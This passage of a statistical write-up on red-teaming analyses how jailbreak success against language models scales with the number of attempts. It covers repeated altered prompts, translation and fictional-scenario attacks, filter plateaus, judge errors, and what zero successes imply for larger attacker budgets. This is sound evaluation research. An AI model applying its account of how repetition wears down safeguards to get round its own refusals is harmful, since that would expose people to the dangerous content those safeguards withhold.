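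Neither Biroli nor Halder and colleagues have settled that question for strong attacks. Biroli's subsets explain the collapse in his own data, but he didn't test GCG or AutoDAN, and he writes that his model does not describe iterative attacks like these. He claims only that a finite list could have produced the results of Halder and colleagues. Halder's group shows that added text changes the distribution of p near its safest end, but they can't establish from a few hundred requests that no harder request exists. Running the same attack on increasingly long lists would test this directly. If the attack creates a floor, the start of the collapse should eventually stop moving as the lists grow. A judge that sometimes flags harmless answers can also create a floor, and Biroli's audit suggests that this happened for the hardest requests on the smaller Qwen model.

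For some purposes the dispute doesn't matter. If a developer is worried about a fixed list of 30 dangerous questions, the attacker's failure rate on that list falls exponentially once the number of attempts per question passes 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the hardest question. But that many attempts may not be enough to break a thirty-first question.

### Requests that an attack never breaks

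The curve can also bend the other way. If a share u of requests has p = 0 for a given attack, survival is

S(N) = u + (1 − u) S₁(N)

where S₁ is the survival of the rest. ASR then levels off at 1 − u, and the exponent of S falls towards zero instead of rising.

A filter can produce this pattern when the attacker keeps sending the same text. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the filter LlamaGuard-3-8B screened each request before it reached a Llama model. The attacker encoded each of 100 requests in one fixed way and sent each encoded request 100 times. The filter blocked every copy of 86 requests, passed every copy of 10 and gave mixed verdicts on only 4. The attack succeeded on 13 requests, and more repetition could hardly have raised that above 14, because the other 86 never reached the model.

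When the attacker varied the characters instead, 53 of the requests passed the filter at least once, but only 16 of them led to a successful jailbreak. A plateau under one attack can therefore disappear under another.

A plateau can also be temporary, because requests with a very small p look unbreakable until the number of attempts approaches 1/p. Biroli's longest run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 4 of the 400 requests unbroken according to Granite, 25 according to the HarmBench classifier, and 43 when a jailbreak counted only if both flagged it. His fit assumes that all of these requests would eventually break. If the 43 are unbreakable, survival under the strictest rule will never fall below 10.8%.

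The models are also hard to compare when many requests remain unbroken. In the test on 200 HarmBench requests, 86 remained unbroken after all 1,950 attempts under one of the two stricter rules, and 135 under the other. Under both rules, the log-normal, Beta and power-law forecasts were all within 0.04 of the measured value, so those results give little reason to prefer one tail over another.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits success rates for four kinds of attack with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. Repeated attempts would produce this curve if some requests were unbreakable and all the others had the same small p. But the paper measures the attacker's computing resources rather than the number of attempts, so its fits do not directly test the curves described here.

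### The direction of the error

Depending on which of these possibilities holds, a power-law forecast could be too high or too low. The table compares survival for four made-up test sets that agree at 10 and 100 attempts. The first follows a power law. In the second, p is never below 0.001. In the third, p has a log-normal distribution. In the fourth, a fifth of the requests have p = 0, so the attack never breaks them.

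| Budget N | Power law | Floor at p = 0.001 | Log-normal | One-fifth unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.001% | 4% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | practically 0 | 0.02% | 22% |

At 30 attempts, the four curves all lie between 63% and 67%, a difference that a test on 159 requests could easily miss. A tester who fits a power law to any of them will forecast that roughly 20% of requests survive 10,000 attempts. This forecast makes the model look safer than it is if the true left tail is thinner, as in the second and third columns of survival figures, and less safe than it is if some requests are unbreakable.

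Most of the errors that Hughes et al. and Feng et al. reported are of the first kind. A thin tail would explain them, although reshuffled records and imperfect fits also contributed. The repaired image forecasts have the clearest errors in the other direction.

Both effects can occur in one test set. Suppose that 5% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow the log-normal column. A power law drawn through the results at 10 and 100 attempts would forecast 22% survival at 10,000 attempts, but the true figure would be 9%. The power law would underestimate the attacker's success up to about 25 million attempts and overestimate it beyond that.

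## Whether attempts are independent and successes are real

Every curve described so far relies on the assumptions that each recorded attempt was new and each recorded success was a harmful answer. When either assumption fails, the data can bend or plateau for reasons unrelated to the model's resistance.

### Sending the same text to a deterministic model

At temperature 0, a language model should always give the same response to the same text. A thousand attempts with unchanged text then amount to one attempt, so p is either 0 or 1 and ASR@1,000 equals ASR@1. Responses from commercial services still vary slightly at this setting, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to rounding and to splitting work between machines. Their curves for unaltered text at temperature 0 were nearly flat, showing that this variation rarely helps an attacker.

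According to *Depth, Not Breadth*, attempts can differ only if the text changes between them or the model or defence responds at random. The paper reports that some of its own data met neither condition. One attack rewrote each request with a fixed template, so all 100 attempts on a request used identical text, and the researchers ran the target model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of how the server grouped its work. Each response was genuine, so reading them would not have revealed the problem, and the survival formula still gave a plausible-looking number. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated every test.

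As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over requests. In their repeated tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A ratio of 0.01 over 100 attempts would mean that the model gave the same response all 100 times. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same stock refusal every time.

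### How often a successful copy works again

The check finds duplicates, but attempts can be dependent even if every response is different. Hughes and colleagues tested how much success depends on the particular altered copy by taking copies that had produced a harmful answer and sending each one 100 more times. The table shows how often they worked again.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
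|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These figures average 28.6% at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0. The paper's caption gives 32% and 47%, which don't match its rows.

Successful copies usually fail when sent again, but they do far better than new copies, so success depends on both luck and wording. About half of the requests to GPT-4o had not succeeded after 100 attempts, so a new copy of one of those requests probably has at most a 1% chance of success. A copy that has already worked has an average chance of 24% of working again.

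Let q be the chance that a particular copy succeeds. The request's p is the average of q over all possible copies. Copies with a high q are more likely to succeed the first time, so the chance that a successful copy works again is the average of q² divided by the average of q. If every copy had the same q, this would equal p. A repeat rate of 24% with p = 0.01 could arise if one copy in 24 had q = 0.24 and the rest never worked.

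These differences between copies matter only if a tester sends the same copies repeatedly. If every attempt uses a new copy, each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. In the example, 1,000 new copies would almost certainly break the request. Ten copies sent 100 times each would break it only about 35% of the time, because there is a 65% chance that none of the ten can work. The check for distinct responses could give a ratio near 1 in both cases.

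*Escaping Alignment* proves that, for the same total number of responses, using new copies of a request does at least as well on average as drawing repeated responses to fewer copies. Its log-normal forecasts use 30,000 responses per request, but these came from only 100 copies of each request, so they contain less information than 30,000 independent attempts would.

### What temperature 0 changes

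When Hughes and colleagues resent successful copies at temperature 0, most worked either nearly every time or almost never. The copies probably came from the main runs at temperature 1. If so, the model's most likely response was harmful for about a third of them, and for the rest the harmful answer was a less likely response that was sampled by chance.

Altered copies of a prompt still work at temperature 0 because the text changes each time, but the attack's success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by more than half.

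An attacker who keeps sending one fixed text has nothing to replace the randomness lost at temperature 0. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a fixed template succeeded on 95 to 98 of 100 requests across four undefended open models at temperature 1, and on 74 to 86 at temperature 0. Most of the successes at temperature 0 presumably came on the first response.

### False positives over many attempts

Suppose a request has p = 0, so the model never answers it, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. False flags then build up as real successes would with p = 0.001, so the request has a 63% chance of being marked as broken within 1,000 attempts. To keep this chance below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one in 200,000 harmless responses.

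This is one reason to distrust the 100% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured with the refusal-phrase judge, compared with 50% under a stricter judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of responses, over 99% of requests would count as jailbroken after 100 attempts, even if the model had refused every time.

Some judging errors occur even without many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first among eight attacks under the judge that searches for refusal phrases, with a 96.0% success rate, but last under the stricter judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A translation contains no refusal phrase, so the judge that searches for such phrases would make the same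 mistake however often it scored the response.

It also isn't always clear which judge is stricter. The judge that had rejected most of the translations found a success rate of 37.3% for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes.

### Checking the judges by hand

Biroli labelled 500 responses from the smaller Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts. He counted a response as harmful even if the harmful content was partial or degraded, and left out 37 responses he was unsure about. After weighting the sample to match the full run, he estimated that 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged and 88% of those both flagged.

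Even if 79% of flags are correct, that is not accurate enough for long runs. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 11,200 of the run's 4 million responses. If 21% of those flags were wrong, it made about one false flag per 1,700 responses. If these errors were spread evenly over the requests, the classifier would mark practically every unbreakable request as broken within 10,000 attempts. Requiring both judges to agree would lower each unbreakable request's chance of being wrongly marked only to about 80%.

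The errors were spread unevenly across requests. On the 20 requests that seemed hardest to break, Biroli checked 97 responses that only Granite had flagged, and 2 were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests, enough to give each request a 76% chance of a false flag within 100 attempts. The exponential collapse he measured beyond 111 attempts with Granite as the judge therefore probably reflects its errors on these requests.

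The judges also missed real successes. Of 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed as harmless, 3 were harmful. The sample is small, but responses that both judges passed made up 95% of the run, so the judges together probably missed more harmful responses than they caught.

When the success rate is high, a judge's errors can have little effect on the number of requests counted as broken after many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that switching to a stronger judge lowered the success rate for individual attempts on Qwen2.5-7B from 67.3% to 51.8%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts stayed at 98 out of 100. In other tests, the paper's main judge and a safety classifier disagreed by up to 58 percentage points on the share of requests broken. The classifier was not used as the main judge because it also flagged responses that repeated a harmful request without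 answering it.

The definition of success matters even if the judge applies it correctly. In one test of a defended model in the same paper, 67 of 100 requests produced an answer that counted as harmful, but only 24 produced one with specific, usable details.

### The false plateau from manual regrading

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove false positives in two stages. During the runs, they ignored flagged answers that had 50 words or fewer, barely differed from the request, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decode the text. People then read the remaining flagged answers. But nobody resumed a run that had stopped at a false flag, which produced the plateaus described earlier.

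The size of this effect depends on how hard the request is. Let e be the judge's false-positive rate per attempt. When p and e are small, the chance that a real success comes before a false flag is about p/(p + e). With e = 0.001, this is 91% for a request with p = 0.01 but 9% for one with p = 0.0001. Allowing more attempts does not raise the 9%, because a false flag usually stops the run long before it reaches the limit. The regrading therefore removes real successes mainly from the hardest requests, which matter most for extrapolation.

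If a false flag stopped a run at attempt 400 and resuming it is too expensive, the tester can record the request as unbroken after 400 attempts and treat the results of any further attempts as unknown. The beta-binomial method can use this record because it allows the number of attempts to differ between requests.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid.

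The first section's comparison of 392 responses per request with a single response fails the first condition. To show how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study used the same requests and about 50 attempts to compare 17 jailbreak methods. The best reached 88% on Llama 2, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures can't be ranked exactly, but a new attack should have to beat plain repetition before anyone attributes its success to its design.

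Changing the search can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests led the fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five responses and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, it trailed by 50 points.

The second condition can fail even with the same judge, requests and number of attempts. If t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and e is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the expected measured success rate for single attempts is

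t × true rate + e × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the mix of errors differs, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This could happen if the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

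Repeated attempts can make a very small difference in measured success rates look important. Suppose a request has a true success probability of 0.001 per attempt on each of two models, and the judge catches every harmful answer. The judge makes no false flags on the first model but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses on the second. The measured success rates for one attempt are then 0.1% and 0.2%, a difference that few tests could detect. After 1,000 independent attempts, the measured rates of at least one success are 63% and 86%.

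Published results suggest that judges err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge, but 36% on Sonnet and 64% on Haiku under a ChatGPT judge. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

The requests can also be invalid, meaning that a model can answer them without having been jailbroken. Among the 160 requests in the 17-method study, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

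### Errors that shift the curve and errors that change its slope

The table applies three kinds of error to the made-up power law from the first section. It shows the share of requests that a tester would record as unbroken.

| Budget N | No errors | Judge misses 70% of harmful answers | Judge flags 0.1% of harmless answers | Same false flags, regraded but not resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 29% | 18% | 21% |
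| 1,000 | 10% | 14% | 3.7% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 7% | 0.0002% | 13% |

A judge that misses 70% of harmful answers shifts the curve, so the tester needs about 3.3 times as many attempts to record the same survival, but the slope at large budgets stays the same. Harmless requests that the model answers immediately also shift the curve, because they lower survival by the same proportion at every budget.

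False positives at a rate of e per attempt multiply survival after N attempts by (1 − e)^N, which changes the slope of the curve. The floor that Halder and colleagues proposed under p, the per-attempt success probability, has exactly the same effect. A tester therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether none of the requests is very hard to jailbreak or the judge occasionally makes mistakes. Regrading the successes without resuming the runs that false positives ended bends the curve the other way, towards a plateau of 13% in this example.

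Duplicate attempts can shift the curve or change its slope. If half the attempts repeat earlier ones at every stage of the run, the curve shifts by a factor of two. If the attack runs out of new variations against a deterministic model, the curve is flat from that point. Temperature can also change the slope by changing the spread of p, as described in the first section.

Missed answers shift the curve without changing its shape only if the judge misses the same share for every request. Biroli's results for the larger Qwen model are close to such a shift. Over most of the measured range, the exponent under the HarmBench classifier matched the exponent under Granite at about seven to eight times as many attempts. On the smaller model, the shape changed. Replacing Granite with the HarmBench classifier more than doubled the fitted spread of difficulty, from 0.55 to 1.16, which makes the curve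 much less steep once most requests have broken.

A tester can estimate a uniform shift by checking a random sample of verdicts. To find errors in the slope, the tester has to check verdicts on the hardest requests separately, because a random sample will contain few of them.

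## What no success in B attempts says about a larger budget

Suppose a tester makes B attempts on one harmful request and every attempt fails. An attacker then uses the same method on the same model, but can make up to N attempts. The tester has no success rate to extrapolate, but the failures do put an upper limit on the per-attempt success probability p. This limit is useful only when N is well below B. For larger N, any forecast depends on an assumption about how common very small values of p are.

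### The rule of three

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all B of them fail is (1 − p)^B. A large p would rarely produce such a clean record, so the record is evidence against it. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^B = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives B log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/B. After 10,000 failed attempts, it is 0.0003, or 0.03%.

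Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. If a new dye causes no reactions in its first 167 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its risk. That is twelve times the old dye's risk, so the result doesn't show that the new dye is safer.

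A tester who always uses this rule to calculate limits will set them too low at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 3/B. Values of p somewhat below the limit remain plausible. A request with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 10,000 attempts, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### The attacker's chance of success

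If p is exactly at the limit, an attacker with N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.05^(N/B)

Only the ratio of the two budgets matters. The table gives the result for B = 10,000.

| Attacker's budget N | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% |

If a tester has no success in B attempts, an attacker who makes another B attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of success. The lower limit is zero at every budget, because the test result also fits a success rate of p = 0 per attempt. The result is therefore compatible with almost any chance of success for an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts.

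The tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker to keep the upper limit at 5%. For a limit of 1%, the ratio is about 300, so testing for an attacker with 10,000 attempts would take about 3 million attempts on each request.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three describes a worst case, and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. They propose 2/(5B) as a best estimate of p. With B = 10,000, this is 0.00004, which gives an attacker a 33% chance of success with 10,000 attempts and a 98% chance with 100,000. These percentages treat the estimate as exact, although p remains very uncertain after B attempts with no success.

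Testing more requests lowers the limit on the share of requests an attacker can expect to break, but not the limit on the chance of breaking at least one. Suppose the tester makes 10,000 attempts on each of 30 requests and all of them fail. The chance of this is about e^(−B × the sum of the 30 values of p), so the 3/B limit applies to the sum. An attacker who also makes 10,000 attempts on each request should then break at most about 3 of the 30 on average. With 100,000 attempts on each, the limit rises to 19. The chance that at least one request breaks has the same upper limit as in the table, 95% at 10,000 attempts, so the longer list doesn't help a developer who can't tolerate a single success.

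The limit also fails if the tester picks out the requests with no successes after seeing the results. If all 159 HarmBench requests had p = 3/B, about eight of them would show no success in B attempts by chance. If the tester applied the rule only to those eight, the limit would only just hold for each one, and if p were slightly larger, it would be too low for all eight.

### Clean records with correlated attempts

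Engineers face the same problem when tests of safety-critical software, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, show no failures. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

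*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) suggests an approximate correction for jailbreak tests, taken from survey statistics. If the attempts come in groups of m related versions, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the tester divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 attempts count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit on p rises from 0.03% to 0.1%. If the tester instead sends ten altered copies 1,000 times each, with the same correlation, the 10,000 attempts count as about 100, and the limit rises to 3%.

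Outsiders can do these calculations only if the developer publishes the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful outcomes and the trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but testers had drawn five responses to each prompt. Readers can't calculate the success rate per response because the 4 is a number of prompts, not responses.

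### Adding a distribution of p

The rule of three doesn't distinguish between the values of p below its limit, so a forecast beyond B attempts also needs an assumed distribution of p. Under the Beta distribution, survival at large budgets is proportional to N^(−α). The chance that a request unbroken after B attempts is still unbroken after a total of N is therefore

S(N) / S(B) ≈ (B/N)^α

Feng and colleagues' anchored formula gives the same result when the measured success rate is zero. For a total of 10B attempts, that result is 10^(−α).

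| α | Still unbroken at 10B | Still unbroken at 100B | Budget at which half have broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% | about 1,000B |
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% | 5.7B |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 2B |

These totals include the tester's own attempts. An attacker who makes B new attempts brings the total to 2B, and succeeds with probability 7% if α = 0.1, 24% if α = 0.4 and 50% if α = 1. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 95% on the same attacker's probability of success.

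The percentages don't depend on B, provided that B is well above β. With α = 0.4, the chance of surviving the next tenfold increase is 40% after either 100 or 10,000 failed attempts. The longer test is still more useful, because it extends the forecast to budgets a hundred times larger. But the fraction that survives each further tenfold increase depends only on α, and a test with no successes gives no information about α.

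The result is different for the other tails described earlier. If the clean requests are unbreakable, all of them survive to 10B. With a log-normal tail, a smaller fraction survives each successive tenfold increase in the budget.

The next table shows how many requests that were still unbroken at one budget stayed unbroken after ten times as many attempts. The figures are calculated from the text success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts in the Best-of-N experiments on 2024 models.

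| Model | Unbroken at 100, still unbroken at 1,000 | Unbroken at 1,000, still unbroken at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 71% |

A request that survived 1,000 attempts therefore had between a one-third and a three-quarters chance of surviving to 10,000, depending on the model. On five of the six models, a smaller fraction of requests survived the second tenfold increase in attempts than the first, so a forecast with a constant α would have overestimated safety. Claude 3 Opus is the exception, probably because of the false plateau described earlier. The reshuffling of the records also affects these fractions somewhat.

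### How much the prior contributes

A prior is the distribution a statistician assumes before seeing the data. With plenty of data, the choice of prior usually matters little, but with no events it can determine the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this for the new X-ray dye, using Beta priors with α = β that statisticians often treat as neutral. With α = 1, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 1.8%, the same as under the rule of three. As α approaches zero, so does the limit, even though the data from the 167 patients are unchanged.

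They recommend using what doctors already know about the risk. Their example assumes an average risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old dye, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the upper limit after the series with no events is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

The Beta distribution that matches those two judgments has α = 0.042. It implies a 91% chance that the new dye will cause no reactions in the next 1,500 patients, compared with about 10% if the new dye had exactly the old one's risk. The two judgments were about ordinary levels of risk, but fitting a Beta distribution to them also fixed how much probability lies extremely close to zero, which nobody had considered separately. The same thing can happen when a tester fits a Beta distribution to requests that are fairly easy to jailbreak and uses it for a request that no attempt has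 jailbroken.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a method that needs fewer assumptions. An assessor states only the probability that p lies in each of a few ranges. The method then finds which distribution of p consistent with those statements gives the lowest chance of completing the next m trials without a failure (in a jailbreak test, a successful attack).

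Suppose the assessor believes there is a 50% chance that p is at most one in a million and has no view about how the other 50% is distributed. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of surviving 90,000 attempts is 46%. After 10,000 attempts without a success, Salako and Muhammad's formula puts the worst-case chance of surviving 90,000 more at 55%. In that worst case, the other 50% is all at p = 0.00003, where a model would survive the test about 72% of the time but almost certainly break during the next 90,000 attempts.

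If the assessor starts with only a 10% belief that p is at most one in a million, the worst-case chance is 9% before the test and 15% after it. In both cases, seeing no successes adds less than ten percentage points. Most of the result comes from the initial belief, which needs separate support, such as evidence about how the model's safeguards work.

### Why the fits fail when nothing broke

A tester can't use regression on the clean results to estimate α instead of choosing it. The fitted line uses the logarithm of −log(ASR), and log(ASR) is undefined when the success rate is zero. The version of the regression that Kazdan and colleagues print has the same problem. If the tester discards the budgets with a success rate of zero, no points remain to fit.

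The beta-binomial method does accept a record without successes, but its answer is useless. The following derivation is original and does not come from the papers that proposed the method. A request that survives all B attempts contributes the factor S(B) to the likelihood, which we can write as a product:

S(B) = [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + B − 1)/(α + β + B − 1)]

If all K requests survive all B attempts, the likelihood is S(B)^K. Each fraction in the product is below 1 when α is positive and rises towards 1 as α shrinks, so the likelihood keeps increasing as α approaches zero. In the limit, survival is 100% at every budget, and the fit predicts that no attacker will ever succeed. This prediction is the same however large K and B are.

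Increasing β also raises the likelihood towards 1, whatever the value of α. There is therefore no unique best fit, and the result depends on where the fitting program starts and the range it searches. If the program stops at α = 0.01, the anchored formula predicts that 98% of requests will survive 10B attempts. If it stops at 0.001, the figure is 99.8%. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their fit converges as the number of attempts grows, but they restrict α and β to a fixed range and assume that every request eventually breaks, so the proof doesn't help with a limited record in which nothing has broken.

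The forecast can still be unreliable after a few successes. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds. The likelihood is then greatest when α and β grow together without limit, which gives every request the same p of 1 in 15,900. The fit predicts a success rate of 99.8% at 100,000 attempts. If a second attempt succeeds on the same request, the fitted α falls to about 0.005, because one unusually easy request now explains both successes. The second success therefore lowers the forecast for 100,000 attempts to about 4%.

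### Borrowing an exponent

Since α can't be estimated from the clean results, a tester may use a value from a test in which some requests broke. These values vary widely. The next table shows the ones Feng and colleagues fitted, with the range across their two judges, and the implied chance that a clean request remains unbroken after ten times the tested budget.

| Attack and target | Fitted α | Still unbroken at 10B |
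|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.15–0.16 | 69–71% |
| ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B | 1.01–1.44 | 4–10% |
| Altered text on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31–0.37 | 43–49% |
| Altered text on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54–0.81 | 15–29% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72–0.99 | 10–19% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51–0.64 | 23–31% |

Taking α from another model assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way on both models. This assumption fails for ADV-LLM, whose α on Llama is at least six times its α on GPT-4.1-mini. Taking α from another attack is no safer. On GPT-4.1-mini, a tester who used the α from Jailbreak-R1 would expect at most 19% of clean requests to stay clean against ADV-LLM at ten times the budget, but the fitted values for ADV-LLM imply about 70%. Even changing the judge can nearly double the answer, as it does for altered text on Llama.

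An earlier model from the same developer isn't necessarily a better source for the exponent, because developers change their safeguards between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1 on the same set of requests and attack types. The newest of the three was the least robust, and the models failed in different places. The round on Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. These are success rates rather than exponents, but they give little reason to expect a model's exponent to match its predecessor's.

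The most defensible source for the exponent is a set of easier requests tested with the same attack, model and judge. This still assumes that the request with no successes belongs to the same distribution as the requests that were jailbroken. A developer may have trained the model especially hard to refuse questions about biological weapons, or screened them with a separate filter. An exponent from requests about insults or petty fraud would then describe a different population.

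If 10,000 attempts all fail, any p above 0.0003 is implausible, so a forecast for larger budgets depends on how requests are distributed below that value. But an α fitted to 100 attempts per request comes mostly from requests with p above 0.01. To use that α in the forecast, the tester has to assume that the distribution keeps the same shape over the next two or three powers of ten. A longer run on the easier requests can test part of this assumption. If the fraction of unbroken requests that survive a tenfold increase in attempts changes from one increase to the next, as it did for most of the 2024 models, α isn't constant and the tester shouldn't extend it further.

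### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how strongly a clean result should favour one hypothesis about a model over another. Suppose harmful answers have probability p₁ per trial if the model is unsafe and a lower probability p₀ if it is acceptable. After n independent trials with no harmful answers, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

This factor is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio close to 1 means the result is weak evidence, because both kinds of model would probably have passed.

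Kaur's main example uses a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, and assumes a harm rate of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the test produces no harmful responses, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who was 50% confident that the model was unsafe should lower that only to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the confidence to about 7%. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, and therefore rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

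If the acceptable rate is always half the unsafe rate, reducing the odds of the unsafe rate tenfold takes 458 clean trials when that rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling. That many clean trials can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

The same formula applies to repeated attempts on one request. Suppose p is one in a million under one hypothesis and one in ten million under the other. An attacker with a million attempts has a 63% chance of success in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer, but 10,000 failed attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.991, which is almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

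Kaur also explains that one run of a test can be informative if acceptable and unsafe models respond to it very differently, because the likelihood ratio depends on that difference. Suppose a skilled team's campaign gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which lowers a 50% belief to 10%. Matching this with single prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. Three independent failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of 729.

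These success rates are only illustrations, so a tester who wants to use the argument has to estimate both. Estimating the rate on unsafe models requires a reference model known to produce the harmful answers. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The rate on acceptable models is harder to measure. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a single failure would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier responses.

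Even if the tester's campaign is powerful, an attacker who can run the same campaign for longer may still succeed where the tester failed. The 90% success rate comes from reference models that usually break within the tester's budget. If a model instead breaks with probability p = 0.000001 per attempt, a test of 10,000 independent attempts would detect the weakness only 1% of the time, so a clean result would barely distinguish this model from one that never breaks. To detect the weakness reliably, the tester needs a method with a much higher p against the model, or a measurement that detects weakness before any attempt succeeds.

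## Forecasting the most dangerous input among many

Sets of jailbreak attempts with no successes can still carry very different risks, because each refusal counts the same however close the model came to answering. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that closeness directly. From as few as 100 inputs that all appear to fail, they forecast how dangerous the worst input among tens of thousands will be.

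The forecast starts from the *elicitation probability* of an input, which is the chance that a single response to that exact text shows the target behaviour, such as giving instructions for a toxic gas. This is the quantity q from the discussion of resending successful copies.

ASR@N averages success over a list of requests as the number of attempts on each one grows. Jones and colleagues fix the request, increase the number of different inputs, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among them. The highest one matters because attackers can reuse and share an input. Suppose one input in 10,000 works half the time and the rest never work. Attackers who send a new input each time need about 14,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Once somebody publishes the input that works, everyone else needs only one attempt for the same chance.

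### A line through the ten highest scores

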